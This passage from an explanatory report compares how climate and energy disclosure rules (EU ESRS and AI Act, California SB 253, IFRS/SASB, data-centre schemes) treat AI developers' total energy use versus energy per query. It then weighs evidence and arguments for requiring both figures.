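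The EU's climate standard for company reports, ESRS E1, covers total energy use and gross emissions in all three scopes. The first version, from 2023, also requires emissions per euro of revenue. It requires energy per euro of revenue only in sectors that the EU classes as having a high climate impact. These include transport but not information and communication, so an airline must report energy per euro of revenue and a software company does not have to.

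The EU then agreed amendments in 2025 and 2026 that limit the duty to companies with more than 1,000 employees and more than €450 million in turnover. EFRAG, which drafts the standards, proposed removing 61% of the mandatory data points but kept total energy use and gross emissions in its draft. The revenue ratios matter less because readers can calculate them from the totals and the revenue in the same annual report, but they can't work out the number of queries this way.

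### Activity figures for airlines and for software companies

IFRS S2, a climate standard that the International Sustainability Standards Board issued in 2023, applies where governments adopt it. It requires companies to disclose gross emissions in all three scopes but does not require a general intensity ratio. Companies must also consider the industry metrics in the SASB standards, which list the figures investors in each industry are likely to want. These include activity figures, which are much better for airlines than for technology companies.

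| | Airlines | Software and IT services | Internet media and services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | Fuel used, Scope 1 emissions | Energy used | Energy used |
| Activity | Available seat-kilometres, revenue passenger-kilometres, revenue tonne-kilometres, load factor, departures | Licences or subscriptions, data-processing capacity, data storage | User activity, as the company defines it, data-processing capacity, data storage |

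An airline's investors can calculate fuel per seat-kilometre, per passenger-kilometre or per tonne-kilometre, see how full the aircraft were, and separate traffic growth from changes in efficiency. The figures come from traffic statistics that airlines already keep in standard units.

A software company's activity figures do not measure the work its computers do. Data-processing capacity is the maximum work they could do, and subscriptions count customers regardless of how much they use the service. If the invented developer's subscriptions grew from 20 to 24 million while its energy use doubled, energy per subscription would rise by two-thirds, from 16 to 27 kilowatt-hours. An investor might conclude that the service had become less efficient, although energy per request had halved for both chat and agents.

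The internet-media standard comes closer. A chatbot developer using it could measure user activity by queries or by monthly users, and figures from two developers that chose differently would not be comparable.

### California's first reporting year

OpenAI and Anthropic have been private companies for most of their history, which has exempted them from many disclosure rules. California's Climate Corporate Data Accountability Act, or SB 253, applies to public and private American companies that have more than $1 billion in annual revenue and do business in the state. Marketplace's *California wants receipts on AI’s impact on climate change* (2026) reports that the law covers about 2,500 companies, including the big AI companies, and that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had published a carbon report before.

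The California Air Resources Board (CARB), the state's air-quality regulator, runs the programme. Its first regulation took effect on 12 October 2026, according to WilmerHale's *Climate Disclosure Update* (2026). CARB had postponed the deadline for the first reports, on Scopes 1 and 2, from 10 August to 10 November, according to Linklaters' *California SB 253 CARB defers first year reporting deadline to November 10*.

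Public accounts do not show whether the AI developers filed. Marketplace's coverage six days after the deadline named no company that had reported. On 4 December, Nowak and van Veen (2026) wrote in *Why OpenAI's Climate Impact is a Human Rights Issue* that they had found no information from OpenAI on its worldwide climate and human-rights impacts. Their organisations have filed a complaint about OpenAI with United Nations human-rights experts, so they are not neutral.

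In the first reporting year, some developers could comply without submitting any emissions data. CARB's *California Corporate Greenhouse Gas Reporting* (2026) exempts companies that were neither collecting emissions data nor planning to when CARB announced its enforcement policy in December 2024. CARB asks them only for a letter confirming this. Companies that do report may submit figures they already have, and the law's requirement for limited assurance, an outside check, is suspended for the year. According to Deloitte's *California Air Resources Board Releases Resources Related to SB 253 Reporting*, everything companies submit through CARB's online platform, apart from contact details, will become public.

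Even a complete Scope 1 and 2 report might include little of the energy used by a developer such as OpenAI, which rents its data centres. The next table shows where the invented developer's Year 2 emissions would appear, excluding those from manufacturing equipment.

| Who runs the servers | Scope 2 (tonnes of CO2) | Scope 3 (tonnes of CO2) |
|---|---|---|
| The developer runs all of them | 255,200 | 0 |
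| A cloud company runs the agent tasks | 123,800 | 131,400 |
| A cloud company runs everything | 0 | 255,200 |

SB 253 would have closed this gap in 2027, when Scope 3 reports were due to begin. On 9 November 2026, the day before the first deadline, a federal appeals court held that the Scope 3 requirement probably violates the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech. The court left the Scope 1 and 2 requirements in place.

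According to WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026), the majority treated Scope 1 and 2 figures as commercial speech because they are facts about a company's own operations that matter to investors. Courts review rules on commercial speech less strictly. In the majority's view, Scope 3 concerns "diffuse third-party conduct", so the strictest test applies and the requirement probably fails it.

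Rented servers fit that description poorly. When a cloud company's machines answer ChatGPT queries, they are doing OpenAI's own work, and their electricity use is far easier to trace than the emissions of a customer driving to a shop. But the court ruled on the Scope 3 requirement as a whole, with no exception for rented computing. A narrower law that covered only the electricity used to run a company's own services might fare better in court.

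The business groups that brought the case also argued that California could have produced its own estimates instead of compelling companies to report, but the court rejected this. Experience with AI supports the court on that point, since outside tests of one openly available model have given results that differ sixfold, and outsiders cannot test closed models this way.

The ruling settled only a request for a preliminary injunction, so the case continues. A lower court must now decide whether the Scope 3 clause can be separated from the rest of SB 253. If it cannot, the Scope 1 and 2 requirements could be blocked too.

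CARB is writing the rules for 2027 and later. Under its proposal, a company would have to recalculate its earlier reports if a change in structure or accounting altered its base-year emissions by more than 5%, according to Farella Braun + Martel's *CARB Holds July 2026 Public Workshop*. The base year would be the company's first reporting year, so a developer that sent a letter instead of a report in 2026 would start its series a year later, and readers would not see any growth in its emissions before then.

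Federal rules add little. The Securities and Exchange Commission adopted a rule in March 2024 that would have required large listed companies to report Scope 1 and 2 emissions if they were material to investors. It suspended the rule within weeks, after opponents sued, and stopped defending it in court a year later.

When a company publishes no total, outsiders estimate one. Nowak and van Veen cite an estimate that OpenAI will cause 115.78 million tonnes of CO2 between 2026 and 2030. That is about 23 million tonnes a year, more than Google's whole reported footprint of 18.8 million tonnes in 2025. The estimate comes from Leitmotiv, a think tank that van Veen co-founded and that joined the complaint to the UN. Nowak and van Veen write that companies are bound by the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, but the principles create no new legal obligations. The complaint asks experts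 for an opinion and cannot compel OpenAI to publish a figure.

### Data centres: detailed reports, public averages

The EU has the most detailed reporting scheme for data centres. The Energy Efficiency Directive of 2023 covers data centres with an installed computing power demand of at least 500 kilowatts. Computing equipment at that threshold would use about 4.4 GWh a year at full load. Under Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364, operators must report data to a European database each year, including the data centre's total energy use, the energy its computing equipment uses, its water use, reused heat, renewable energy, server and storage capacity, and the volume of data entering and leaving.

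These figures yield four ratios: PUE, water use per kilowatt-hour, the share of energy reused as heat and the share from renewable sources. The scheme therefore provides both totals and ratios for the same site and year, which most company reports on AI do not.

However, it has no useful measure of AI activity. Data traffic is a fair proxy for the work of a video service but a poor one for a chatbot, because text answers contain so little data. A 500-token answer is about two kilobytes, so an hour of high-definition film, at around three gigabytes, moves as much data as 1.5 million answers. At 0.3 Wh each, those answers would use 450 kilowatt-hours. A data centre that switched from streaming films to answering questions could therefore report much less traffic while using much more energy.

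The reports also describe whole buildings, so an operator that houses several AI developers sends one total for the site. The database does not assign that energy to individual developers or separate AI from other computing.

The public sees very little of this. The delegated regulation requires the Commission and national governments to keep the figures for individual data centres confidential, and the Commission publishes totals and averages for each country and for the EU. However, the directive itself requires governments to make operators publish much of the same information, except where the law protects business secrets. How much an operator publishes depends heavily on how broadly its country interprets that exception.

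National aggregates include total energy use, so they can show growth but not who is responsible for it. A country could report a flat total even if one developer doubled its energy use while use at twenty older sites fell.

Germany's Energy Efficiency Act, as parliament passed it in 2023, has a lower threshold of 300 kilowatts and sets a maximum PUE of 1.2 for data centres that open from July 2026. A PUE limit makes each new data centre more efficient but does not limit their number or size. If data centres with a PUE of 1.2 replaced older ones with a PUE of 1.5, they would use 20% less electricity for the same computing, but 25% growth in computing would cancel the saving.

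The European scheme may soon produce ratings as well. The title of the 2024 regulation describes it as the first phase of a common rating scheme for data centres, and the Commission announced a wider efficiency package for 2026. A rating based on the four ratios would show customers which data centres waste least, but not how much energy each one uses.

The United States has no comparable database. The Energy Information Administration, the federal agency for energy statistics, can order companies to answer surveys, and in early 2024 it used an emergency procedure to ask cryptocurrency miners for their electricity use. A mining company and a trade association sued, and within weeks the agency dropped the survey and agreed to destroy the answers. The dispute was largely about the use of the emergency procedure, so the outcome is weak evidence of what the agency could do through its ordinary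 procedure, which includes public comment.

In 2024, Senator Edward Markey's Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act proposed a federal study and a voluntary reporting system for AI, but the bill did not pass.

State laws have concentrated on planned demand. Under a 2025 Texas law, SB 6, customers seeking connections of 75 megawatts or more must tell the utility if they have made a similar request elsewhere in the state, which helps grid planners avoid counting one project twice. The requirement covers requested capacity, not the energy a data centre later uses. Mary Nichols, a former chair of CARB, told Marketplace that people are beginning to realise how little they know about what data centres do and use.

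### AI models under the EU's AI Act

Article 53 of the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, to keep technical documentation on each model. Under an annex to the Act, this must include the computing resources used for training and the model's known or estimated energy consumption. A developer that does not know the energy figure may estimate it from the computing resources, according to *Energy and resource efficiency*, a page from Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur. The duty took effect in August 2025, and the Commission gained powers to enforce it a year later.

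The annex does not specify whether "energy consumption of the model" means training, use or both. MLex's *AI model providers asked to contribute to EU study on energy consumption* (2026) describes the duty as covering training and operations. In practice, developers look to the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary way to show that they comply with the Act. The *Model Documentation Form* in the code's transparency chapter treats training and inference very differently.

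| Stage | Item | What the developer must enter |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Duration | Calendar days and hardware days |
| Training | Computation | Number of arithmetic operations |
| Training | Energy | Megawatt-hours, measured or estimated |
| Inference | Computation for a benchmark task | Number of arithmetic operations, with the task and hardware |
| Inference | Energy per query or in total | Nothing |
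| Inference | Queries or tokens served | Nothing |

The form's inference entry is for computation, not energy, so the form omits total inference energy. The summary by the Green Software Foundation, an industry body, nevertheless lists energy consumption during inference among the form's requirements.

A regulator could try to convert computation into energy:

energy per token = operations per token ÷ operations per joule

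Suppose a developer enters 10¹⁷ operations for a task that generates 100,000 tokens, or 10¹² operations per token. If the hardware performs 2.5 × 10¹¹ operations per joule in everyday use, each token takes 4 joules and a 500-token answer takes 2,000 joules, or 0.56 Wh. If the hardware achieves twice that rate, the answer takes 0.28 Wh. The actual rate depends on how busy the machines are, which the form does not cover. To calculate total energy use, the regulator would also need the number of tokens the developer serves.

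The training entry is a total for each model rather than each year. A developer might document 310 gigawatt-hours for one model, about what Grok 4's final training run used, and 50 for the next. Experiments that never lead to a product in the EU have no documentation, so adding up these entries would not give a developer's annual training energy.

The public sees none of this unless a developer chooses to publish it. The form assigns each item to one or more recipients: the AI Office (the Commission's AI regulator), national authorities, and companies that build products on the model. Regulators receive their items only after the AI Office makes a request that states its legal basis and purpose. Companies that build on the model receive theirs without asking, but the Act's list for them does not include energy, so a business choosing between two models cannot use the documentation to compare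 their energy use. The code only encourages developers to consider publishing some of the information.

The Act also exempts developers of free, open-source models from this documentation unless the model poses a systemic risk. The code lets developers leave out training energy when they cannot estimate it because a compute or hardware provider has not given them critical information.

Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, complained to the EU Ombudsman in October 2025 that the missing-data exemption contradicts the Act and makes the duty unenforceable (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU lawmaker files complaint over AI Act’s energy disclosure application*). His textual argument is strong. When measurements are missing, the Act already allows an estimate from computing resources, and a developer knows roughly how many chips it used and for how long. Chun and colleagues also obtained energy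 records from some of OpenAI's cloud providers, which suggests that tenants can get the data when they ask.

The exemption applies only to developers that follow the code. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed it in 2025. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Both still have to meet the Act's documentation requirements, but they can choose how to show that they do.

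From April to 15 May 2026, the Commission consulted AI developers for a study on measuring the energy use and emissions of AI during development, training and inference. Their answers will inform a measurement framework for the Act and possibly an energy and emissions label for AI, according to Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement*. Measuring inference would fill the largest gap in the form. A label like the ones on refrigerators would most naturally rate energy per task, so regulators would still need a separate rule to obtain totals.

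### Voluntary standards that produce only ratios

The Green Software Foundation's Software Carbon Intensity specification, which the International Organization for Standardization adopted in 2024, is a ratio by design:

software carbon intensity = (*E* × *I* + *M*) ÷ *R*

*E* is the energy the software uses, *I* is the emissions per kilowatt-hour of the local grid, *M* is a share of the emissions from making the hardware, and *R* is a unit of activity that the developer chooses, such as a user or a query. For Google's median Gemini prompt, the formula gives 0.093 grams when *I* is the location-based grid average, the same as the location-based count of Google's emissions.

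The specification does not allow offsets or clean-power certificates to lower the score, so a developer can lower it only by using less energy, less hardware or a cleaner grid. That makes it a better measure of engineering than a market-based figure, but, like any ratio, it does not show growth in total emissions. Anyone who calculates the score already has the total, because it is the numerator, *E* × *I* + *M*, and could publish it in one more line.

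The AI Energy Score, which Hugging Face and several partners launched in February 2025, works like an appliance label. Testers run a model on a fixed set of 1,000 queries for a given task, measure the electricity the graphics chips use, and award one to five stars relative to other models on the same task. The comparison avoids differences in traffic, cooling and user habits because testers use the same queries and the same type of chip for every model.

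Those controls also make the score less representative of real use. The score leaves out CPUs, memory, idle machines and cooling, which together account for 42% of the energy in Google's full per-prompt figure. For closed models, it also depends on developers agreeing to run the test.

### The rules side by side

In the table, "calculable" means that the rule does not require the figure, but readers can work it out from figures the rule does require. Activity entries give the unit because units such as revenue are much less useful for separating growth from efficiency than passenger-kilometres or queries.

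| Rule or standard | Total | Activity | Intensity | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GHG Protocol Corporate Standard | Scope 1 and 2 emissions | No | Optional | Public, if the company publishes a report |
| UK energy and carbon reporting | Energy and emissions | Calculable, in the company's chosen unit | At least one ratio | Public |
| GRI 302 and 305 | Energy and emissions | Calculable, in the company's chosen unit | Yes | Public, voluntary |
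| ESRS E1 | Energy and emissions, all scopes | Revenue, from the accounts | Per euro of revenue in the 2023 version, otherwise calculable | Public |
| IFRS S2 with SASB, airlines | Fuel and emissions | Seat-, passenger- and tonne-kilometres | Calculable | Public |
| IFRS S2 with SASB, software | Energy and emissions | Subscriptions, capacity, storage | Calculable, but a poor guide to efficiency | Public |
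| California SB 253 | Scope 1 and 2 emissions, Scope 3 blocked | No | No | Public |
| EU data-centre scheme | Energy for each site | Data traffic, capacity | PUE and three other ratios | Regulators see each site, the public mostly sees aggregates |
| EU AI Act and Model Documentation Form | Training energy for each model | No | Computation for one inference task | Regulators, on request |
| Software Carbon Intensity | No | No | Emissions per chosen unit | Developer decides |
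| AI Energy Score | No | No | Chip energy per 1,000 test queries | Public, voluntary |

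## Should AI developers have to publish both figures? Evidence and arguments

None of the main reporting rules requires AI developers to publish both total energy use and energy per query, so nobody can yet measure the effects of such a requirement. The nearest evidence comes from car buyers, American power stations, British listed companies and stock markets.

### How people read a ratio

Americans compare cars by miles per gallon (MPG), which divides activity by energy rather than energy by activity. Richard Larrick and Jack Soll of Duke University found that people misjudge fuel savings when they rely on this figure, which Macmillan Learning's *Framing Fuel Efficiency* calls the MPG illusion. Over 10,000 miles, going from 12 to 14 MPG cuts fuel use from 833 gallons to 714, saving 119 gallons. Going from 28 to 40 MPG looks like a much bigger improvement but saves only 107 gallons.

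In one experiment, Larrick and Soll asked 77 students to rank five car replacements by how much fuel each would save over a fixed yearly distance. Sixty per cent ranked them by the gain in miles per gallon (MPG), and 1% ranked them by the fuel saved. On average, the students ranked a change from 34 to 50 MPG first, although a change from 18 to 28 MPG saves twice as much fuel.

In another experiment, Larrick and Soll tested whether showing gallons per 100 miles alongside MPG helped people choose the upgrade that saved more fuel. They asked 171 adults which half of a town's fleet to replace. Upgrading 100 cars from 15 to 19 MPG would save 14,035 gallons a year, and upgrading 100 cars from 34 to 44 MPG would save 6,684. Of the 78 people who saw only MPG, 25% chose the larger saving, compared with 64% of the 93 who also saw gallons per 100 miles.

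The second group had no extra information, because anyone can calculate gallons per 100 miles from MPG with simple division. Most people evidently don't do the division, which is a reason for AI developers to publish total energy use instead of expecting readers to multiply energy per query by the number of queries.

Reporting watt-hours per query does not create the MPG illusion, but reporting queries per kilowatt-hour would. Going from 1,000 to 2,000 queries per kilowatt-hour saves 0.5 Wh per query, while going from 4,000 to 8,000 saves only 0.125 Wh. A more serious risk with AI is that readers will take a fall in energy per query to mean a fall in total energy use. The car experiments did not test this because they held the distance fixed. Researchers could test it cheaply by showing one group a developer's energy per query and another group the same figure with the total, then asking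 both whether the developer's energy use had risen.

### What mandatory reporting changed

Since 2011, the American Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program has required facilities that emit 25,000 tonnes or more a year to report their emissions. The Environmental Protection Agency publishes the figures on an interactive website. The programme sets no limits on emissions, so it is a fairly clean test of disclosure alone.

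Yang, Muller and Liang (2021), in *The Real Effects of Mandatory CSR Disclosure on Emissions*, studied the effect of a mandatory disclosure programme on power stations, whose emissions the government had already published in a less convenient form. They compared plants in the programme with plants outside it, before and after it began, using 16,075 yearly records from 2004 to 2018. Plants in the programme cut their CO2 per megawatt-hour by 7% relative to the others. The cut was about 10% at plants owned by listed companies and 6% at the rest, which is consistent with pressure from shareholders.

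The improvement disappeared when Yang and colleagues looked at whole companies. Where a company in the programme also owned plants too small to report, emission rates at those plants rose by 25% to 56%, depending on the statistical model. In the journal version, Yang, Muller and Liang still conclude that companies moved emissions to plants outside the programme. The evidence for this is weaker than for the 7% figure. In 93% of the company records the owner had at least one reporting plant, which leaves only about 50 for comparison, and the 25% estimate is only marginally significant.

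The researchers also measured emission rates instead of tonnes, so even the 7% drop does not show that total emissions fell. By the break-even rule, a plant that generated 7.5% more electricity would have cancelled it. Yet *Emissions Disclosure Requirements Lower CO₂ Output* (2021), a summary for general readers from the National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that "emissions fell by more than 7 percent". If professional economists can report a rate as a total in an article about disclosure, newspaper readers can make the same mistake with energy per query.

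Bauckloh, Klein and colleagues (2022), in *Under Pressure?*, studied the same programme and measured both quantities for whole companies worldwide. Reporting companies improved their carbon intensity by about 18.5% more than other companies did, but their total emissions rose 29% relative to those of the other companies after the programme began.

Bauckloh and colleagues state that total emissions fell 43.3% at unaffected companies and 14.6% at reporting ones. They reach the second figure by adding 28.7 percentage points to −43.3%, but percentage changes should be multiplied, which gives 0.567 × 1.287 = 0.73, a fall of 27%. Reporting companies still cut less than the others, but the gap is smaller than the paper states. Part of it may also come from changes in which companies the data cover. The average company appears in fewer than six of the ten years, and if smaller companies entered the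 database late, average emissions would fall even if no company cut its own. However, Bauckloh and colleagues report similar results from a check that follows each company over time.

According to Tomar's *Greenhouse Gas Disclosure and Emissions Benchmarking*, industrial facilities other than power stations cut their emissions by 7.9% after their emissions data became public, apparently because managers could compare their plants with competitors'. Measuring emissions without publishing them seems to have had no effect.

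Britain offers the closest parallel to paired disclosure, because since 2013 its listed companies have had to publish total emissions and an emissions ratio in their annual reports. *The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance* (Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2021) compared these companies with listed companies elsewhere in Europe. It used the EU emissions trading system's verified records for individual factories and power stations, which companies could not adjust to look better in their annual reports. The British companies' emissions fell about 8% relative to the comparison group, and their gross profit margins did not change significantly. *Mandatory Corporate Carbon Disclosure* (Jouvenot and Krueger, 2019) estimated the fall at about 16%, but relied on figures companies volunteered and outside estimates.

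| Study | Rule | Intensity, relative to comparison group | Total, relative to comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | US, power plants | −7% at reporting plants, no clear change for whole companies | Not measured |
| Bauckloh and colleagues | US, whole companies | About −18.5% | +29% |
| *Greenhouse Gas Disclosure and Emissions Benchmarking* | US, industrial facilities | – | −7.9% |
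| Downar and colleagues | UK, listed companies | −10% to −13% | −8% |
| Jouvenot and Krueger | UK, listed companies | – | −16% |

The British rule introduced the total and the ratio at the same time, so its results cannot show which one mattered. Downar and colleagues also counted only emissions from the companies' own sites. They left out purchased electricity, which causes most of an AI developer's emissions, whether the developer or its cloud provider buys it. They found smaller cuts at companies with many sites, several lines of business or more emissions abroad, and the largest AI developers fit that description well.

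Even a successful mandate would do little to change AI's total energy use. Google's electricity use grew 37% in 2025, and growth at that pace would offset an 8% cut in about three months. Developers short of chips would probably also use any efficiency gain to answer more queries. The argument for mandatory disclosure therefore has to rest mainly on what other people can do with the information. The American results matter more for the design of the rule, because they suggest that companies may respond to a partial rule by moving emissions outside it, which an AI developer can do by renting servers.

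### What investors respond to

If investors already reward companies for low emissions, they would have a use for AI developers' figures and could press for them. Researchers disagree about whether investors reward low emissions and about which figure matters to them.

Bolton and Kacperczyk (2021), in *Do investors care about carbon risk?*, found that American companies with higher total emissions earned higher stock returns, after allowing for company size and other known influences. They suggest that investors demand a higher return to hold shares in heavy emitters because governments might tax or restrict carbon. They also found that large institutions avoid some companies based on emissions per dollar of sales, but only in a few industries.

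Aswani, Raghunandan and Rajgopal (2023), in *Are Carbon Emissions Associated with Stock Returns?*, re-examined the evidence for 2005 to 2019 and found that returns rose with total emissions only where a data vendor had estimated the emissions, not where companies had disclosed them. Estimates make up more than 70% of the figures in standard American databases. They follow almost mechanically from a company's size, sales growth and industry, so the higher returns attributed to carbon risk may instead reflect growth. Emissions intensity had no link with returns, a result that Bolton and Kacperczyk had also reported but treated as secondary.

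Both sides accept that totals matter for society, but they disagree about which figure suits a single company. Bolton and Kacperczyk object that intensity can make a large company look cleaner than a small one that contributes far less to the world's emissions. In a rejoinder with the same title, Aswani, Raghunandan and Rajgopal (2023) compare two companies that make 50 units each at 2 tonnes per unit with ten companies that make 10 units each at 3 tonnes per unit. Each of the ten looks cleaner by company total, at 30 tonnes against 100, but together they emit 300 tonnes against 200 for the same output. They add that a company could halve its total by splitting in two.

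They also argue that company size and total emissions are so closely correlated that a statistical model can hardly separate their effects. In their tests, direct emissions have a slightly negative, statistically insignificant link with returns when size is left out, and a positive link when it is included. This gives some reason to doubt Bolton and Kacperczyk's finding but does not refute it, because smaller companies in the same data earned higher returns, so leaving size out also distorts the result.

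Atilgan, Edmans and colleagues, in an article for CEPR, a network of economists, offer a different explanation. They found that heavy emitters tend to beat analysts' profit forecasts, and that the three-day periods around quarterly earnings announcements account for 30% to 50% of the extra return. This suggests that some of the extra return came from unexpectedly good profits rather than from compensation for risk. They conclude that markets may treat emissions as a cost to society that the polluter does not bear, so governments need to act.

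Stock returns reveal little about whether investors would use an AI developer's energy figures, but the dispute does show a problem with estimating what companies don't disclose. An estimate based on a company's size doesn't reflect whether it is more efficient than its competitors. AI has the same problem. Sustainable AI Group estimates the energy use of closed models from more than 2,400 test runs on open ones. If a developer halves the energy needed to serve its closed model, the estimate stays the same until the group changes its method. The dashboard also assumes by default that electricity comes from on-site gas plants emitting 640 grams of CO2e per kilowatt-hour, nearly twice Google's grid average. Users can change that setting, but only the developer knows the correct value.

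### What a duty to publish would be for

Grid planners have the most practical need for disclosure. Data centres are built faster than power plants and transmission lines, and the IEA warns that a mismatch could raise electricity prices in some places. Operators often ask for larger grid connections than they need at first and fill their buildings gradually, so planners cannot infer demand from connection requests. The IEA asks for more robust projections that draw on greater disclosure from technology companies.

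A company-wide annual total would help grid planners only a little. A data centre that uses 876 GWh a year might draw a steady 100 megawatts or swing between 50 and 150, and the grid has to meet the peak. The IEA reports that the load of AI servers can swing by more than half their rated capacity within a second. If the purpose is grid planning, the reporting duty should cover each large site and include peak demand as well as yearly energy.

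Intensity is useful to planners because the amount of work and the energy used per unit of work can change at different rates. The invented developer's work for users quadrupled while energy per unit of work halved, so query energy doubled from 219 to 438 GWh. A planner with only the totals might expect another doubling, to 876 GWh. If work quadruples again but energy per unit falls by only a quarter, the developer will need 1,314 GWh. A planner who knew both rates could prepare for that case.

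Requiring both figures would also make companies' claims easier to check. Joshi points out that journalists widely reported Altman's 0.34 Wh although OpenAI gave no method for it. No one outside Google can test Joshi's suspicion that the median-prompt figure makes the whole system look better than it is. A total for Gemini would settle the question, possibly in Google's favour. When reporting is voluntary, companies choose which figure to publish. Bauckloh and colleagues cite studies in which poor environmental performers were more likely to volunteer information, to protect their reputations.

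The lack of common figures has hurt public debate. According to OpenAI's *How much water and electricity does AI use?*, some early estimates had a single 100-word email using a bottle of water. Chun and colleagues compare that estimate with Google's figure of five drops per prompt and observe that public estimates disagree about what to count. Joshi describes commentators making the opposite mistake by taking Google's figure for one typical prompt as confirmation that generative AI does no environmental harm. A published total would have either weakened that claim or properly supported it.

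### Trade secrets

Query volumes are commercially sensitive. A rival that knew the invented developer's annual query energy, 438 GWh, and its mean of 0.583 Wh per query could divide the first by the second and get 751 billion queries a year. With an estimate of revenue, the rival could then work out how much the developer earns per query.

Developers are selective about what they keep secret, though. Google has announced its monthly token counts when they showed fast growth, and airlines publish their passenger-kilometres in a highly competitive market. Developers can also report growth without exact volumes, and each way of doing so leaves out different information.

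| Form of publication | What rivals learn | What readers lose |
|---|---|---|
| Index against a fixed base year | Rate of growth | The developer's size |
| Exact figures, a year late | Last year's volume | The current trend |
| Bands, such as 1 to 2 trillion queries | Size to within a factor of two | Growth inside a band |
| Figures for a regulator only | Nothing | Everything except what the regulator releases |

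An index that sets the first year at 100 loses less of the relevant information than delayed publication or bands do. Delayed figures go out of date quickly in this industry, where Google's token count grew 49-fold in a single year. Bands can hide growth. For example, a developer growing 37% a year could start near the bottom of a band and still be in it two years later, after growing 88%.

The evidence gives the least support to reporting only to a regulator. American power stations improved their emission rates after the government made existing data easy for the public to find, and industrial facilities seem to have responded to publication rather than measurement. Confidential figures could still help grid planners. A sensible compromise would be for developers to give the regulator exact figures and publish an index along with their total electricity use, which Google, Microsoft and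 Meta already publish for their whole businesses.

### Shared machines and unsettled definitions

Several AI developers may share one data centre, and any rule for dividing the energy used by its idle machines and cooling among them is partly arbitrary. Suppose a site uses 100 GWh a year. Developer A's work uses 30 GWh directly, developer B's uses 50 GWh, and idle machines and cooling use the other 20 GWh.

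| Rule for the shared 20 GWh | Developer A | Developer B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to direct use | 37.5 GWh | 62.5 GWh | 100 GWh |
| Equally, because each reserved half the machines | 40 GWh | 60 GWh | 100 GWh |
| Left out | 30 GWh | 50 GWh | 80 GWh |

The choice between the two sharing rules changes A's figure by 7%, while leaving out the shared energy omits a fifth of the site's electricity. Airlines face the same problem when they divide emissions between passengers and freight, and the choice of rule can matter far more there. IATA's rule of dividing by weight is also a convention, but readers can compare figures from airlines that follow it.

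An agreed rule for AI is possible, because OpenAI has already assigned its queries a share of idle and cooling energy in rented buildings. Its cloud providers supplied records for only part of its capacity, so a duty on developers would work better if cloud companies also had to hand over the data. Reports would also have to label rented electricity, since the cloud company counts the same kilowatt-hours and adding the two totals would count them twice.

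The lack of an agreed definition of a query is a better reason for delay. A rule written in 2023 for questions and short answers would fit agents poorly. But regulators can start with the electricity used at each site, which meters already record and operators can report without defining a query. In the EU, operators of data centres of 500 kilowatts or more already report it to a database. Site totals combine the work of several customers, so they would be a first step, followed by each developer's share and the activity figures.

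Even then, a developer could avoid a reporting threshold by dividing its work among small sites. Twenty sites of 400 kilowatts each would add up to 8 megawatts, but none would have to report under a 500-kilowatt rule. For this reason, Yang and colleagues recommend standard mandatory reporting without thresholds. For AI, it may be enough to apply the threshold to the total for everything a developer runs or rents.

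Some companies will object to the cost of publishing both figures. British companies' margins did not suffer under the 2013 rule. Profitability fell from 10.2% to 9.1% at American companies in the reporting programme and from 10.7% to 10.4% at other companies, but Yang and colleagues do not claim that the programme caused the difference.

### Growth through efficiency, and savings elsewhere

Aswani and colleagues' objection to company totals also applies to AI. If a developer that uses 0.2 Wh per query wins a billion queries a day from a rival that uses 0.4 Wh, its own energy use rises by 73 GWh a year and the rival's falls by 146 GWh, so their combined use falls by 73 GWh. A reader who saw only the first developer's total would blame it for the increase, even though combined use fell.

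Publishing both figures answers this objection, because readers can see that the growing company is the more efficient one. They would still need to know where its new queries came from. If fewer than half of those queries would otherwise have gone to the rival, the two companies' combined energy use rises despite the better efficiency. Ryanair's claim about passengers who switch from other airlines leaves out the same information.

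Developers can also argue that AI saves energy in other industries. The IEA estimates that well-documented uses could save more than 13 exajoules a year by 2035, about 3% of the world's final energy use. That is roughly 3,600 TWh, almost four times what the IEA expects all data centres to use in 2030. The saving depends on companies overcoming shortages of skills and data. The IEA calculates that faster economic growth from AI could raise energy demand by 1% to 4% in 2035, which could cancel the saving.

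A developer should therefore report such savings separately, with evidence for each, and never subtract them from its own total. The factory that saves the energy already records the saving in its own accounts. If the invented developer subtracted 700 GWh of claimed customer savings, it would report energy use of −62 GWh even though data centres used 638 GWh on its behalf.

### When energy per query is enough

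Total energy use has almost no bearing on whether someone should ask a chatbot a question. At 0.33 Wh each, twenty questions a day use about 2.4 kWh a year, less than 0.1% of a German household's electricity. *Your Laptop Is the Least Efficient AI Data Centre* (Adolf, 2026) compares one answer with a few seconds of household use. Its household figure of 9 Wh a minute is too high, since the annual consumption it gives works out at about 6 Wh a minute, but the comparison holds. At OpenAI's median of 0.15 grams of CO2e per query, about five million queries emit as much as one economy seat on the Zurich–San Francisco flight, averaged over all passengers.

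A total could mislead such a person. Someone who read that Google used 43.6 TWh might give up a useful tool to save a few watt-hours and then take a flight without considering its energy use. Ratios also help with choices that totals cannot. For example, Adolf finds that running a model on one's own computer usually takes more energy per token than running it in a data centre, which many people would not expect.

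This argument is sound for ordinary chat and supports publishing energy per query prominently, but it is weaker for heavy users. If a delegated coding task uses an estimated 150 Wh, twenty tasks a day would use about 1,100 kWh a year, a third of a German household's consumption. A programmer could not tell this from a median, so users need a figure for each kind of task. The argument also does not apply to universities that estimate their electricity use, planners who build power lines or voters who live near a data centre, because they need to know the total energy used by all the queries.

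### Where companies, researchers and lawmakers stand

Companies have mostly preferred to decide for themselves what to disclose. Chun and colleagues call disclosure part of OpenAI's stewardship of natural resources and write that the company owes people a clearer answer. Google published its method voluntarily, and Mistral called its own report a contribution to a global environmental standard. The form in the EU's code of practice omits inference energy, so signing the code does not show support for publishing it. Business groups have gone to court against California's requirement to report totals.

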